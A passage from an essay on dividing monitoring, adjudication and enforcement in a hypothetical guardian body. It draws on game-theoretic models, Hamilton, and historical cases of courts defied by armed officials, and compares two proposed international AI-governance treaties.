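A shared supplier can disable several forces at once, even if they have no beliefs in common. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines in airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide. A guardian whose five forces ran the same software could lose all of them on the day of a launch. Earlier it seemed useful for the enforcer to buy its fuel from outsiders, who could then refuse to supply a usurper. If there are several forces, each should buy from different outsiders, because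 anyone who controlled a shared refinery would control every force that depended on it.

Three of the forces have to be able to fight together, and keeping them different puts this at risk because forces with different radios, maps and habits may fail to do so. They also need to agree on what a valid order looks like, so recruits from all five could learn the charter together for a few weeks and do the rest of their training separately.

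Corrupt forces might fight for the defector, but the arithmetic rests on another generous assumption, that they stay out of the fight while the honest forces enforce a ruling. If the group with the probes has a strength of 30 and each of the five forces has a strength of 10, three forces can match the group. If two corrupt forces join the group, the three honest ones would face a strength of 50. To match the group and both corrupt forces, each force would need a strength of 30, for a total of 150, compared with 30 for a single enforcer.

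At that size, any one of the forces could stop the launch alone, so only the charter would require three to act, and a force could break that rule. The division would still protect against a seizure of power, because a usurping force would face four others of equal strength. But a single force of any size could quickly overrun a courtroom, so the division would protect the adjudicator only if the other forces came to its defense.

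### When the forces disagree

Separate forces can also fight each other even if none of them is corrupt. If the adjudicator rules against the probes by a single vote, three forces may try to stop the launch while the other two decide the ruling is invalid and defend the site. A single enforcer might carry out the ruling or refuse to, but its members would probably not fight each other.

Fear can start a war as well. Say that peaceful service is worth 40 to a commander, a surprise attack on her by another force would leave her with −50, and striking first would leave her with −10. If she thinks the chance of being attacked is x, she strikes first when

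−10 > 40(1 − x) − 50x,

which means that x must be above about 0.56. If a surprise attack would destroy her force and leave her with −200, she strikes first once x is above about 0.21. Her rivals can make the same calculation. They know that she is more likely to attack if she is frightened of them, which gives them more reason to be frightened of her.

The monitor could reduce this danger by publishing the positions of all five forces, and the charter could place their bases far enough apart that none could surprise another. But that distance would also slow down three forces that have to meet at the same launch site. Shared keys avoid the problem because there is only one force, but anyone who defeats the lock controls all of it. If the guardian used existing national forces, it would inherit the quarrels of governments that already fear one another.

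### Who monitors, rules and acts in two AI proposals

Two recent proposals for controlling AI divide enforcement among states. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the more detailed. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval.

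A technical body would track AI chips and inspect the places that house them. The United States and China would also run their own separate monitoring, other members would use their satellites and spies, and whistleblowers could report to any of them. With this many monitors, no single one could hide a project by not reporting it. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, the two strongest enforcers. They would never depend on it to find targets, so it would have little power over them.

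An Executive Council would rule on violations. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. These two countries would also be the parties to the most dangerous disputes, so it is hard to accept the council as a neutral arbitrator, a role MIRI's *Summary* describes as possible. Either country could veto a surprise inspection of its own data centres and, if findings of violation also need consensus, a finding against itself.

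Under the draft, any member state could act without a prior ruling if it had "credible evidence" that somebody was building superintelligence or was about to. It should try measures such as sanctions first if there is time, but as a last resort it could sabotage computers, seize chips or launch military strikes. The draft forbids annexation and regime change, and requires the state to announce publicly what its targets are and when the action will end. The council reviews the action afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate. The United States or China might be able to veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

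A commander who disabled the launch site on day eighty-five without a ruling would be guilty of usurpation under the guardian's charter, but a state that did the equivalent under this agreement could be within its rights. Scher and colleagues give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, hoping that other states will wait for a ruling. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

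Under the agreement, any one of five states can decide to bomb a project, which is in effect the top row of the table. A real threat is very unlikely to escape, but if each of five capable states has a one in ten chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them attacks it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The agreement's permission rule also favors blocking, since a training run in the monitored range needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

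*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the danger of superintelligence, is a variant of the treaty that handles adjudication better. Five of its council's fifteen members are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and a conference of all the treaty's parties elects the other ten. A majority can approve an inspection or find a violation, so a great power can't veto a case against itself. The treaty's agency also keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. But each state still has the same right to attack without a ruling, so better adjudication gives the council no more control over force before it is used.

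The other proposal, for multi-sovereign deterrence, would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites under an international organisation. The organisation would monitor how people used AI there, while member states watched both the organisation and each other. There would be no separate court, so members would vote on how to respond to a violation, and harsher responses would need more votes. The organisation could then cut a state off from AI models or chips. Members could also switch chips off remotely themselves, perhaps with only 30% voting in favour. As a last resort, any state with the means could fire missiles at a data centre.

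With twenty members, six votes would be enough to use the switch. If each member has a 50% chance of voting to stop a real threat, at least six will do so 98% of the time, while a majority will do so only 41% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the switch, six or more will want to about 1% of the time. A low threshold makes sense here because members can turn the chips back on. It makes much less sense for missiles, but the proposal leaves those to one state's judgement.

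| | Scher and colleagues | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | A technical body, the United States and China separately, and other members | The international organisation and its members |
| Who rules | The United States and China, by consensus | Members, by votes with different thresholds |
| Who acts | Any member, without waiting for a ruling | The organisation, a minority of members with a switch, or one state with missiles |

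The remote switch is the main advantage of multi-sovereign deterrence, because it gives members an option between voting and going to war. But the organisation would control most of the chips and the most advanced AI, so it could become the predominant branch itself. The proposal relies on national missiles to restrain the organisation, and puts the data centres in remote areas so that a strike would kill few people. This is close to Madison's argument about the militias. The technical body in the MIRI draft has no comparable resources, so it is much less likely to usurp power, but this also makes the United States and China harder to restrain.

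Neither proposal separates ruling from enforcement very far, since the states that vote or sit on the council also own the weapons. Both also rely heavily on chips staying where they are. A guardian could put switches in a factory that builds probes, but once the probes had left, nobody could count on a signal from Earth to stop them.

### Whether plural institutions are enough

Goldstein and Salib think that ordinary liberal institutions already stop one body from dominating all the others. They are responding to *AGI and Lock-in*, which describes a scenario where most of the world's powers agree to create an institution with detailed, lasting goals and the strength to defend itself. Goldstein and Salib cannot see why groups in a plural society would agree to that. Democracy works partly because the losers of an election expect another chance, which regular elections, separated powers and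 individual rights help to preserve. Groups that want binding deals can already use contracts and legislation, which last for shorter periods. By this reasoning, a guardian with an unbeatable enforcer would be more like a dominating body than a safeguard against one.

They also doubt that an early seizure of resources has to be permanent. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once dominated its industry, but governments can break up a monopoly, and trade tends to move resources to whoever values them most. They expect the same in space, where they would let the first arrivals claim medium-sized pieces of property. They think harms that reach everyone everywhere are very rare.

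The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, forty-one years after the company was founded. The remedy worked because a court could still reach the refineries and their owners. A court could not reach probes that had been travelling for that long. Goldstein and Salib's institutions are good at correcting mistakes, but nobody can correct an irreversible one.

Plural institutions also leave more groups able to take such an action. Having many independent powers makes conquest harder because a conqueror must overcome their resistance, but launching the probes takes only one group. If each capable group has a 1% chance of launching, the chance that at least one does is 1% with one group and about 40% with fifty. Scher and colleagues reason similarly that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about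 six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They also dispute that power would stay spread among many institutions if things were left alone. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for advanced AI to produce a dominant institution in a liberal democracy, and they think a democratic majority could tax or expropriate such a company. That would work only if the government could still enforce its laws against the company.

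Part of the disagreement is about which irreversible actions are catastrophes. If one group launches probes and twenty others quickly launch their own, the galaxy might end up with many owners who trade. Goldstein and Salib could see this as a good outcome, while a supporter of the long reflection would count every launch as a failure. Goldstein and Salib's argument is much weaker against an action that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to trade, vote or sue.

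Even states that agree about the danger may each wait for another to deal with it. Suppose that any one state can stop the launch, that stopping it is worth 10 to each of them, and that acting costs a state 2. Each would rather somebody else paid. This is a volunteer's dilemma, and if b is the benefit, c the cost and n the number of states, the chance in the mixed-strategy equilibrium that nobody acts is

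(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

The chance that no state stops the probes rises from 4% when two states could stop them to 13% with five and 17% with ten.

The adjudicator can help by naming a particular state or force in its order, so that nobody else has a reason to wait and see. It also has to name a substitute in case the first choice refuses, and perhaps another after that. If each has ten days to respond before the next takes over, going through five uses fifty of the guardian's ninety days.

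## The case for one body that does all three

If finding a willing enforcer takes fifty days, only forty remain for detecting the probes and ruling on them. Ordinary governments can usually tolerate such delays, since a tax that arrives a month late still pays for schools. But a guardian that reaches the launch site on day ninety-one has failed completely. The risk of missing the deadline is the main reason to give all three functions to one body under one director.

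Hamilton made the classic argument for unity in Federalist 70 (1788), which defends giving the executive power of the United States to a single president. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" are much more typical of one person than of several. A government can lose these qualities by appointing two equal magistrates, like the consuls of Rome, or by giving one magistrate a council whose consent he needs. The divided guardian is more like the magistrate with a council. Hamilton expected councillors to obstruct good measures out of vanity, because people often oppose a plan they had no part in making and then feel bound to keep opposing it. An adjudicator that publicly doubted the monitor's first report might find it hard to accept the second one on day seventy.

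However, Hamilton wanted speed only in the executive. He thought haste more often does harm in a legislature, where disagreement makes members deliberate. Disabling the launch site takes speed, but deciding whether the probes are irreversible takes deliberation. His argument therefore supports putting the force under one commander instead of five much better than it supports letting her be the judge as well. He also defended separate courts in Federalist 78.

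Hamilton also thought that a small group of leaders is more dangerous than one, because its members can easily join forces and the public watches a single leader more closely. He cited the decemvirs, ten men who governed Rome while they drew up its laws and then refused to give up power. The heads of the guardian's three bodies could conspire in the same way. But the public can watch a single director only if somebody outside her organisation knows what she is doing, and the people who operate the telescopes would work for her.

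### Approvals in a row

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how requiring extra approvals affects which projects an organisation accepts when every reviewer makes mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if each reviewer in turn approves it. In a "polyarchy", any one reviewer can approve it, even if another has rejected it. If the reviewers are equally good in both, the hierarchy rejects more bad projects but also more good ones.

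The guardian can block an action only if all three bodies do their jobs. If each does so with probability 0.9, instead of the 0.95 assumed earlier, the chance of stopping a real threat falls from 0.86 to 0.729. Over ten attempts, the three bodies have about a 4% chance of stopping them all, compared with 35% for a single body that stops each attempt with probability 0.9.

This comparison overstates the advantage of a single body, though. A single body still has to notice the probes, judge them and stop them, and if it had a 0.9 chance of success at each task, its overall chance would also be 0.729. Merging the bodies prevents only the failures that separation causes, such as a lost report, a quarrel over jurisdiction, or a commander who won't take orders from outsiders. If those make up 4 of each body's 10 percentage points of failure, the merged body stops a real threat with probability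 0.94³, or about 0.83.

Requiring a second approval before blocking a project is worthwhile only if the guardian should let the project proceed when two reviewers disagree, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. Suppose the guardian looks at 10,000 suspicious projects, of which 100 are real threats. Each reviewer recognises 90% of the threats and wrongly condemns 5% of the harmless projects. Two independent reviewers will then disagree about 18 real threats and about 940 harmless projects. The guardian should block all of these if letting one real threat proceed is more than about 52 times as bad as wrongly blocking one harmless project.

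Most supporters of the long reflection would put the ratio far above 52, since only the launch is permanent. When the ratio is above 52, one reviewer does better than two who must agree. But two reviewers who can each order a block do better still, so the best mathematical argument for a single body over a sequence is an even better argument for adding a second body that can block on its own. People who think that delay wastes resources on a cosmic scale may put the ratio below 52, and they should prefer the sequence.

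These results assume that reviewers keep the same standards in every arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz show that a reviewer may be less strict when she knows that somebody else will check her work. A monitor might report doubtful cases and leave the adjudicator to sort them out, while the adjudicator assumes that the monitor has already removed the harmless ones. Suppose that both loosen their standards until each condemns 95% of real threats and 15% of harmless projects. Together they now condemn 90% of the threats, up from 81%, but also nine times as many harmless projects as before. The sequence then has more of the advantages and faults of a single body.

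### The cheapest body to corrupt

Anyone who wants to launch the probes can look for the weakest of the three bodies. Hamilton saw a similar danger in an executive council, where he thought an "artful cabal" could weaken the whole administration. In the guardian, a few judges can do this without winning a vote, because they can appear conscientious while asking for more and more evidence until the ruling is delayed to day ninety-one.

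Suppose the price of corrupting a body is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Corrupting a single body then costs 50 on average. If there are three bodies and corrupting any one is enough, the cheapest costs only 25 on average. A group with 20 to spend could buy its way past the single body 20% of the time and past the divided guardian 49% of the time. The divided guardian also has to protect three sets of officials from bribes and threats with the same money that a single body would spend protecting one.

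However, the group gains much more by corrupting the single body. It can then block everyone else's launches as well as get permission to leave, which is all it would get by corrupting one of three bodies.

Adding a second body at each stage helps with both corruption and mistakes. Letting either of two monitors raise the alarm, as proposed earlier, lifts detection from 90% to 99%. The table covers the case where mistakes are independent, each monitor and adjudicator condemns 5% of harmless projects, and an enforcer carries out 90% of the orders it receives. The single body in the table is the optimistic version that succeeds nine times in ten overall.

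| Design | Real threats blocked | Harmless projects blocked | Average price of getting past the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 5% | 50 |
| Three bodies in sequence | 73% | 0.2% | 25 |
| The same, with a second monitor | 80% | 0.4% | 32 |
| Two bodies at every stage, either of which is enough | 97% | 0.9% | 65 |

In the first two rows, splitting the guardian lowers wrongful blocking from 5% to 0.2% but raises wrongful permission from 10% to 27%. The arrangement in the last row does better than the single body on every measure. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that enough reviewers in the right arrangement can screen projects almost perfectly; the only obstacle is cost.

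A second monitor would add little danger to the guardian because it has only telescopes, but a second enforcer strong enough to act alone could also seize power. If each enforcer independently has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, adding the second raises the chance that at least one is corrupt from 0.1 to 0.19. Five smaller forces, any three of which can act together, would be about as reliable as the two enforcers and much safer. The guardian should therefore duplicate its monitors and adjudicators freely, but not enforcers that can act alone.

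### A hundred and twenty days of work

Spare bodies don't solve the problem of delay. If the monitor, the adjudicator and the enforcer work in sequence and take 40 days each, the enforcer finishes on day 120, a month after the probes leave.

How much time a merger would save depends on how the separate bodies spend theirs. Suppose the adjudicator and the enforcer each spend 15 of their 40 days learning what the previous body already knew. A single body would save those 30 days and finish on day 90, barely in time. Separate bodies could save more by overlapping their work. If the adjudicator starts reading the monitor's raw data on day 20 and the enforcer starts moving its ships on day 40, they can finish on day 80. But the adjudicator doesn't rule until day 60, so for 20 days an armed force is heading to a site it may have no right to enter. An interim hold, which briefly stops the launch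 while the adjudicator deliberates, carries a similar risk.

Merging also removes independent review of wrongful blocks. In the divided guardian, engineers who think the monitor has misread their design can take their evidence to an adjudicator that did not write the report. In a single body, they and the permanent advocate would have to appeal to the same officials who accused the engineers, and a wrongful block might last for decades.

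### Blame and expertise

Another argument for a single body, besides speed, is that it is easier to hold responsible. Hamilton thought that one of the weightiest objections to a plural executive was that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". A governor and his council can blame each other for a bad decision, and he complained that New York's already did this over scandalous appointments. If a guardian divided into three bodies failed to stop a launch of probes, the monitor could say that it reported the probes in good time, the adjudicator could say that the report was thin, and the enforcer could say that the order came too late.

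The charter can make these excuses harder to use. Hamilton was writing about people who share one decision, often in private, but the guardian's bodies have different jobs and hand each other documents. If the charter required a dated report and a dated ruling, and set a deadline for each, the record would show who was late. A single body might conceal more, because the officials who missed the probes would also control the files.

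Blame is also useful only if somebody can act on it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 case about the US Federal Trade Commission, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must be removable by him. Only then can they "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in APR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). His argument depends on voters being able to replace the president. A guardian's director who commands decisive force would be very hard to replace, even though it would be easy to blame them.

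The argument from expertise is harder to answer. Sah and Stiglitz observe that no one ever communicates their knowledge perfectly to someone else. An analyst who has watched the launch site for a year may recognise a fuelling test at a glance without being able to explain how. Her report will omit some of that knowledge, and a judge who has never seen a fuelling test may misunderstand the rest.

Many regulators keep the knowledge they need for detection, adjudication and enforcement in one place. The FTC investigates companies, issues complaints against them and decides whether they broke the law, as a federal appeals court described in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*. But a company that loses can take the FTC to court, as Grolier did. A body that blocks irreversible actions would have no court above it if it held all three functions, so regulators' success is only weak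 evidence that such a body would be safe.

### Walls inside one agency

The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, also limits this combination inside the agency. An employee who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it or advise whoever does, except openly as a witness or counsel. The officer who presides over the hearing may not report to the investigators or discuss disputed facts privately with either side.

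A guardian that combined all three functions could adopt the same rules. The rules would stop an analyst who had spent a year pursuing the probes from visiting the judge's office to fill the gaps in her evidence. She could still explain the fuelling test in the hearing, where the engineers could question her. The judge would also be safer from an investigator who wanted to punish her for ruling against him, because he would not be her boss.

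*Separation of Functions* (1984) notes that the restrictions apply only to employees below the members who head an agency. Those members may approve an investigation and later decide the same case, so the guardian's director could order the analysts to pursue the probes and then rule on what they found. The American law also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which would include much of an enforcer's work. The rules would not make the director less able to seize power, since the enforcer would answer to her and she could ignore the rules.

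Separating functions within an agency also gives little protection against pressure from above. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Court did not say whether its ruling extended to lower officials. *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests this may not matter much, because a president can tell an agency's head what he wants and the head can remove anyone who stands in the way. A judge inside the guardian would be just as exposed if a powerful state could dismiss the director.

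The FTC lost this protection partly because it investigates and prosecutes as well as judges, which led the Court to class it as executive. According to Mondaq's *The End Of Humphrey's Executor* (2026), the Court indicated that the ruling probably does not reach bodies such as the Tax Court, which only hear cases. An adjudicator's own inspectors and payroll office help it check on the enforcer, but they also let a commander argue that the adjudicator is doing executive work and should answer to her.

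A compromise would put the monitor and the adjudicator in one agency, with separate staffs, and keep the enforcer outside. The judges would have easy access to experts, and each case would change organisations once instead of twice. The two staffs would probably share more mistakes, so the agency would need a second monitor outside it and an appeal panel that had no part in the first ruling. Even if the agency issued a ruling by day sixty, the probes could still leave on day ninety if the commander refused to act.

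## Evidence on whether armed bodies obey unarmed ones

Courts have issued many orders to presidents, governors and generals whom they could not force to obey. Some ignored the orders without consequence, while others went to prison. In each of the four cases below, the outcome depended heavily on who else had soldiers.

### Fort McHenry and Little Rock

In May 1861, a month into the American Civil War, the Union army arrested John Merryman, a Maryland planter, for destroying railway bridges its troops were using, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and justify holding him. General George Cadwalader replied through an officer that President Lincoln had authorised him to suspend the writ. Taney then sent a marshal to fetch Cadwalader for contempt of court, but the soldiers at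 the fort would not let the marshal in.

Taney said that the marshal could lawfully summon citizens to help him, but that the garrison would be too strong for them. He wrote an opinion holding that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and had a copy sent to Lincoln, who continued to suspend it. The army held Merryman for several more weeks before handing him to the civilian authorities, who charged him with treason but never tried him. Congress authorised suspension in March 1863, almost two years after Merryman's arrest.

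Lincoln had a legal argument as well as soldiers. The Constitution allows suspending habeas corpus during a rebellion without specifying who may order it, and Congress was not sitting. Many northerners also despised Taney for his 1857 *Dred Scott* opinion, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. A soldier at the gate therefore had an order from his general, a plausible legal reason to follow it, and perhaps little respect for Taney.

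The army went further that October. A father asked a court in Washington to release his son from military service because the boy was under age. General Andrew Porter arrested the father's lawyer for trying to deliver the court's writ and put one of the judges under house arrest. When the other judges summoned Porter to explain himself, Lincoln stopped the marshal from delivering the summons.

A court did better in Little Rock, Arkansas, in September 1957, against a governor who commanded only some of the available soldiers. Orval Faubus had posted the state's National Guard outside Central High School to keep out nine Black students whom a federal court had ordered the school to admit. On 20 September a federal judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the Guard. The students went in three days later, but a crowd of about a thousand gathered outside and the police took the students away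 for their own safety, so Faubus had still kept them out of school despite obeying the order.

President Eisenhower then sent about a thousand soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division and took command of the Arkansas National Guard. Soldiers escorted the students to class on 25 September. Guardsmen who had blocked the door earlier that month obeyed new orders to protect the students, though probably few had changed their minds about segregation.

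No court could have made Eisenhower send troops. In July he had told reporters that he could not imagine sending them to enforce a federal court's order. His soldiers did not end the dispute either, because Faubus closed the city's public high schools for the whole next school year. The court prevailed in 1957 because a president with a larger army took its side against a governor with a smaller one. If a guardian's only enforcer disobeyed, it would have no other force to step in as Eisenhower did, whereas a guardian with five forces might.

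### Moscow and Seoul

On 21 September 1993, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament by decree, although the constitution gave him no power to do so. The Constitutional Court met that night and ruled, by nine votes to four, that the decree was unconstitutional and gave grounds for removing him. Parliament declared the vice president, Alexander Rutskoy, president. Yeltsin ignored both the court and parliament, and the police sealed off the parliament building. On 3 October, parliament's supporters broke through the cordon and tried to seize the main television centre. Army tanks shelled the parliament building the next morning. By the official count, 147 people died.

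The ruling was prompt and public, as a focal point needs to be, but it did not win the army's support. One reason is that the court already appeared to have taken sides. In March, after Yeltsin announced a decree on television, the court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, condemned it before anyone had seen the signed text. The published version was milder. In a referendum the following month, about 59% of voters expressed confidence in Yeltsin. The court was also less than two years old. Even so, the generals hesitated before they sent the tanks, so Yeltsin's victory was less certain than his advantage in weapons suggests. Zorkin resigned as chairman on 6 October. Yeltsin suspended the court the next day, and it did not hear cases again until 1995.

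On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on late-night television and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal the decree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The cabinet then lifted martial law, about six hours after it was declared. The Constitutional Court later credited the outcome partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

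On 14 December the National Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85. CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* notes that twelve lawmakers from his party voted against him. Impeachment suspended him from office, so an acting president took command of the armed forces. Yoon's bodyguards, the Presidential Security Service, stayed loyal to him. When investigators came to his residence with an arrest warrant in January 2025, the guards stopped them with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* adds that the guards practised forming human chains and put up barbed wire. But on 15 January the investigators returned with far more police. Most of the guards stood aside, and officers took Yoon into custody.

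The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April by eight votes to none. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* first addresses whether judges may review a declaration of martial law, and the court held that they may, even though such a declaration is highly political. The presidential office lowered its flag twenty minutes after the decision, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. This speed is less surprising given that Yoon had not commanded the army for sixteen weeks.

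The Russian judges ruled against a president who still commanded everybody, whereas the Korean judges ruled after parliament had suspended the president and the police had overcome the one armed group that stayed with him. The guardian's charter could copy the Korean order of events. If a large majority of the adjudicator's judges voted to open a case against the commander, her deputy would take over until they decided it, so soldiers would not have to choose between the judges and a sitting commander. The deputy would have to keep carrying out existing orders, since a faction that favoured the probes might otherwise open a case just to leave the enforcer leaderless on day eighty-nine.

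South Korea has also made it riskier for guards to stay loyal to a leader who is resisting arrest. In July 2026 its Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon, who is also appealing a separate life sentence for rebellion. The seven-year sentence was partly for using the Security Service to resist arrest, and the court held that the guards' actions were not legitimate security work. A guard who receives a similar order in future will know that the courts have already rejected security work as an excuse.

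Officials did not obey every ruling so promptly. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, had refused to fill a vacant seat on the Constitutional Court, and in February 2025 the court ruled his refusal unconstitutional. International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025) notes that the judges set no deadline for the appointment. Choi said he respected the decision, but he had still not filled the seat when he left the acting presidency a month later. The political scientists Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg argued in *The Value of Vagueness* (2008) that judges sometimes leave an order vague because open defiance of a clear one would embarrass them. The guardian's adjudicator needs to set deadlines, because a commander without one can wait to obey until the probes have gone.

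### Counting disobedience in the United States

Famous cases cannot show how often officials obey. The best recent evidence on this comes from the United States, where more than 700 lawsuits challenged the policies of President Trump's second administration in a little over a year. Thanawala (2026) reviewed hundreds of pages of court records for the Associated Press article *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* is a running list of immigration detention cases in which officials broke an order. It had 300 cases in April 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. The Independent's *What order?* describes an earlier count by the *Washington Post* in 2025.

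| Who counted | What they counted | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanawala | Lawsuits in which a court had blocked the administration, at least temporarily | A district judge ruled that officials were violating an order | 31, or about one in eight |
| Thanawala | Individual immigration petitions | A judge pointed out that officials had not complied | More than 250 instances |
| Pompilio | Immigration habeas cases | A court ordered something specific and officials did not fully do it | About 300 cases, out of an unknown total |
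| *Washington Post* | Court orders against the administration | A judge accused officials of resisting | About 34% of 165 |

The *Post*'s rate is nearly three times Thanawala's, probably in part because the definitions differ. Judges can accuse officials of resisting an order without formally ruling that they broke it. Pompilio counts each case once, however many orders officials broke in it, so her total can be lower than a count of broken orders. In January 2026, for example, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 broken orders in 74 cases. Some of Pompilio's entries are minor, such as a failure to file a document, but she leaves out conduct that infuriated judges without breaking a specific order. Lawfare, the legal publication that hosts her list, found no coordinated public record of non-compliance in these cases across the country and wants the judiciary to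 start keeping one.

Administration officials disputed what an order meant or argued that it didn't cover what they were doing, but they rarely announced that they would disobey it. For example, Judge William Smith forbade the Department of Homeland Security to make disaster relief money conditional on states' cooperation with its immigration policy. The department kept the condition in some grants but wrote that it would apply only if a higher court overturned Smith's order. Smith called this "ham-handed". A commander would be using the same method if she claimed that her order to occupy the launch site had no end date, and a clear order would make this harder.

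The administration denies that it is defying the courts. A White House spokeswoman told Thanawala that it would continue to comply with "lawful court rulings", and a conservative lawyer argued that officials were complying, appealing and winning. This defense has some support, because in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. But an order binds officials until a higher court suspends it, so officials who disobeyed it before then did not comply, even if they later won. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases.

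Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the whole terms of other recent presidents. They were relying on memory, and no other recent president faced so many lawsuits so quickly. But even if their memories are badly wrong, something has changed in the United States, where officials had been used to obeying judges for generations, and it changed without a new constitution or a coup.

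A compliance rate of seven in eight would be poor for a guardian, and the average doesn't show which orders officials are most likely to break. In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered officials to turn back planes carrying accused gang members to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes did not turn back. Officials argued that his spoken order did not bind them and that the planes had already left American airspace. A court can still order a late grant payment a month later, but once the prisoners had reached El Salvador, Boasberg needed a foreign government's cooperation to get them back. Officials who want something badly have most to gain from disobeying when the act is hard to reverse, and the guardian will deal only with such acts.

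### Who the marshals work for

A judge who finds an official in contempt can impose a fine or order the official's arrest. United States marshals would make the arrest. Federal law requires them to carry out the courts' lawful orders, but the Marshals Service is part of the Justice Department. The president appoints the marshals with the Senate's consent, and their director takes instructions from the attorney general. A judge who wanted to jail an attorney general for contempt would have to rely on the attorney general's subordinates, much as the judges of 1861 relied on a marshal who took orders from Lincoln.

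In May 2025, Senator Cory Booker and other Democrats introduced the MARSHALS Act, a bill to move the U.S. Marshals Service into the judicial branch under the control of the Chief Justice and the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. Some federal judges had already discussed whether the courts should have their own armed security force. The law professor David Noll argued that judges may not need new legislation, because the rules of civil procedure let a court appoint somebody other than a marshal to serve certain orders. A judge might then deputise a local police officer to arrest an official for civil contempt.

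None of this would give courts decisive force. The marshals have only a few thousand deputies, and a president could protect an official by surrounding the official with soldiers, as Yoon surrounded himself with guards. But the president would have to order the soldiers to block the marshals in public, and each soldier would have to decide whether to obey. At present, a president can prevent an arrest by having the attorney general tell the marshals not to go, which takes one phone call and may never become public.

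The proposal combines judicial power with some executive power, which is what Montesquieu feared, but a small force that may arrest named people on a judge's written order seems a tolerable exception. For a guardian, this force would be the small courthouse guard suggested earlier, with permission to search for the commander outside the courthouse.

### Publicity and public support

Courts without reliable officers to enforce their orders can still try to embarrass agencies that disobey. The constitutional chamber of Costa Rica's Supreme Court hears many everyday claims against the state for basic services, most of which never attract attention. At one point the court held a press conference to announce that it was monitoring whether agencies obeyed its orders. In *A Public Strategy for Compliance Monitoring*, Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell compared orders issued just before and just after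 the press conference, and found that agencies carried out the later ones roughly two months sooner.

The comparison is good because claims the court decided in one week probably resemble those it decided the next. It can't fully separate the effects of publicity and monitoring, since the court announced both at once. The agencies also had little to gain by disobeying. An official who is slow to provide a service may be overworked or careless, and a reminder can fix that, but it is unlikely to change the mind of a commander who wants the probes. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary dereliction. Two months is most of the ninety days, so an adjudicator that publishes a list of unexecuted orders might gain useful time.

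In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), Vanberg argues that a government obeys the Federal Constitutional Court only when voters both support the court and would notice if the government evaded a ruling. Suppose a government would gain 10 by evading a ruling and lose 40 if this caused a public scandal. It will evade if the chance of a scandal is below one in four. The chance could be that low because voters do not care about the court, or because the ruling concerns a detail of tax law that nobody outside the ministry can follow.

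Vanberg found that in decisions from 1983 to 1995, the court was less likely to strike down laws in complicated areas of policy, where voters would find it harder to notice a government evading a ruling. He reads this as caution about rulings that a government could safely evade. Judges might also defer there because they trust the experts who drafted the law, and the pattern of decisions alone can't rule that out.

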